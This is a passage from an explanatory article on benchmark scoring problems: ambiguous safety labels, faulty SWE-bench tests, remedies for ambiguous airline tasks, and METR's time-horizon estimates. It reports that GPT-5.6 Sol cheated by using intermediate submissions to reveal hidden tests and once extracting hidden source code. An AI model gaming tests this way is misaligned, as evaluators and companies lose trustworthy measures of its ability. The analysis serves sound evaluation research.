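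The proof also assumes new reference answers for each run, but real benchmarks keep theirs fixed. An agent that always reads a rule the same way therefore gets the same mark every time. If its reading differs from the annotator's, this biases the score in every run, so even a perfectly repeatable score could be misleading.

### When the answer is unclear and the task is not

An evaluator can also have trouble classifying what a model did. Shaik, Li and Luo studied this in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (August 2026), which has the same title as the study of conversational agents mentioned at the start. They ran 26 small open models, with up to 4 billion parameters, on five sets of tests. In the safety tests, each answer scored 1 if it was safe, 0 if it was harmful and 0.5 if it was "ambiguous".

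The researchers then recalculated the rankings, scoring ambiguous answers as 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1, or leaving them out. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a GPT-4o judge labelled 55 percent of the answers ambiguous. Depending on how these answers were scored, a model's best and worst ranks among the 16 models differed by an average of 7.4 places. On a simpler test, only 6 percent of the answers were ambiguous, and the average difference was less than one place.

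A harmful request isn't ambiguous in the sense used so far, because the model should refuse it. The "ambiguous" label often meant that a weak model's reply was incoherent or irrelevant, and so neither harmful nor a refusal. The uncertainty is therefore about how to score the reply. Larger models received far fewer of these labels on one of the tests, so the rank changes are unlikely among the models that companies use as agents.

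*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* proposes multiplying the average score by the share of answers that are not ambiguous. Suppose two models each give safe answers half the time, and the rest of the first model's answers are ambiguous while the rest of the second's are harmful. Their average scores are 0.75 and 0.5, but their adjusted scores are 0.375 and 0.5, so the model that gives harmful answers ranks higher. The researchers present the adjusted score only as a diagnostic. Reporting bounds would be safer, and these would be 0.5 to 1 for the first model and exactly 0.5 for the second.

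### Faulty tests in SWE-bench

Many of the faults that auditors find in benchmarks are plain defects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 software tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4 percent of the tasks had serious faults. In 35.5 percent of the tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't, and in 18.8 percent the tests checked for functions that the description never mentioned. Another 5.1 percent had various other problems.

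In one task, the tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description. A programmer could fix the bug correctly and still fail by choosing another name. In another task, the tests came from a change that had fixed three bugs, but the description covered only one of them.

The 59.4 percent figure applies only to tasks that were hard for o3. It represents 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4 percent, though the tasks OpenAI didn't audit may have faults too. Models can also pass a faulty task if the solution was in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the task description didn't mention. The research institute Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

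OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the advice after auditing that benchmark too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Software agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4 percent) broken, and human engineers judged 249 (34.1 percent) broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark is broken.

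The faults were overly strict tests, descriptions that left out requirements, misleading descriptions, and tests that missed errors. The omitted requirements are most similar to the ambiguity in the airline policy. OpenAI didn't count an omission as a fault if the agent could work out the requirement by studying nearby code.

Tests that miss errors make scores too high. The best models pass 80.3 percent of SWE-bench Pro, so if 30 percent of the tasks are broken, they must pass at least a third of the broken tasks. Their success rate on the sound tasks could be from 72 to 100 percent. OpenAI has an interest in blaming failures on benchmarks, since its own models are scored on them, but reporting faults that inflate scores doesn't serve that interest.

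These defects also affect studies that use SWE-bench Pro for other purposes. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, some of the failures that made GPT-5.2-Codex look overconfident may have been correct code that a strict test rejected. But even if 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and the tests had rejected correct solutions to all of them, the model's success rate would rise only from 35 to 65 percent, still below its average forecast of 73 percent.

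### Three time horizons for one model

METR, which tests how well AI systems handle long tasks, had a different scoring problem in June 2026. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same harness. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the model used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and once extracted hidden source code with information about the expected answer.

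| How the evaluator treats runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts cheating as failure. But The Decoder reports that METR considers none of the estimates a reliable measure of the model's abilities. The estimate that excludes the cheating has a 95 percent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post, though it is unflattering to OpenAI.

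These three treatments match the three calculations for the airline tasks, but the uncertainty has a different source. Here it is unclear whether a model that cheated could have found the answer honestly, while the requirements of the software tasks are not in dispute. A company deciding whether to trust the model with its code should count cheating as a failure. A researcher estimating how capable the model could be if it stopped cheating has a reason to look at all three values.

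The cases in this section therefore call for different responses.

| Case | What is uncertain | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrading a ticket to change its flights | What the policy allows | Ambiguity |
| A test that requires an unstated function name | Nothing, since the test rejects correct work | Defect |
| A test that accepts an incomplete fix | Nothing, since the test is too weak | Defect |
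| An incoherent reply to a harmful request | How to count the reply | Contested scoring |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's use of hidden answers | What the run shows about ability | Contested scoring |

### Repairing, reporting or removing affected tasks

An evaluator should fix defects and, where the scoring is contested, publish the result under each rule. There are five main remedies for ambiguity in the policy, and the table shows how each would affect GPT-5's score on the airline tasks.

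| Remedy | GPT-5's result |
|---|---|
| Repair the rule | Unknown until someone runs the tasks again |
| Accept several answers | Between 60.0% and 69.5% |
| Report affected tasks separately | 64.5% on 43 tasks and 32.1% on 7 |
| Publish bounds | 55.5% to 69.5% |
| Remove the tasks | 64.5% on 43 tasks |

Clarifying the rule is the best remedy when its owner can decide what it means. One added sentence settles every task that depends on the clause, whereas Sierra's changes settle one task at a time. In Majumdar's terms, the clarification supplies context that existed but was missing from the task. It doesn't help when the right answer depends on taste, because no fact is missing. The revised benchmark also no longer tests how an agent handles a vague rule, and its scores aren't comparable with older ones.

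A benchmark that accepts several answers can keep the vague rule without penalizing agents for a defensible reading. Majumdar recommends this for tasks with several legitimate outputs. However, a careless agent can then pass by luck, as with the contested returns. The evaluator also has to list every acceptable result in advance, and the annotators of Tau2-Bench missed some that agents later found.

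An evaluator needs only existing results and a list of the contested tasks to report those tasks separately or publish bounds. A separate score shows where a model struggles, but with seven tasks it is very noisy. Bounds show whether the contested tasks could change a ranking, but they are too wide to be useful if many tasks are contested. The two work well together, and an evaluator can publish both while waiting for the policy's owner to settle the rule.

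Removing tasks is simple and leaves a cleaner test. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, part of a public leaderboard for agents, keeps 26 of the original 50 airline tasks. It omits tasks with wrong answer keys, ambiguous descriptions, impossible dates or answers that contradict the policy. HAL still lists the full version, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, with a warning that 24 tasks have known problems.

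Removing ambiguous tasks makes the results less precise. For a model that passes half the tasks, cutting the test from 50 tasks to 26 widens the margin of error from about 14 points to 19. Removal can also skew the results by raising scores without any change in ability. Auditors often start from tasks that models fail, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, so they are more likely to remove tasks that are unfairly strict than tasks that are too easy to pass.

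More importantly, removing ambiguous tasks means the test no longer covers unclear rules, which an agent will still meet at work. It can also hide clear mistakes. In the task where a customer with a family emergency wanted a refund and then a flight change, Mistral failed three of its four runs. In one of them, it concluded that the booking couldn't be cancelled and then cancelled it anyway. The ambiguity about upgrades doesn't excuse that mistake, which an evaluator who removes the task would miss.
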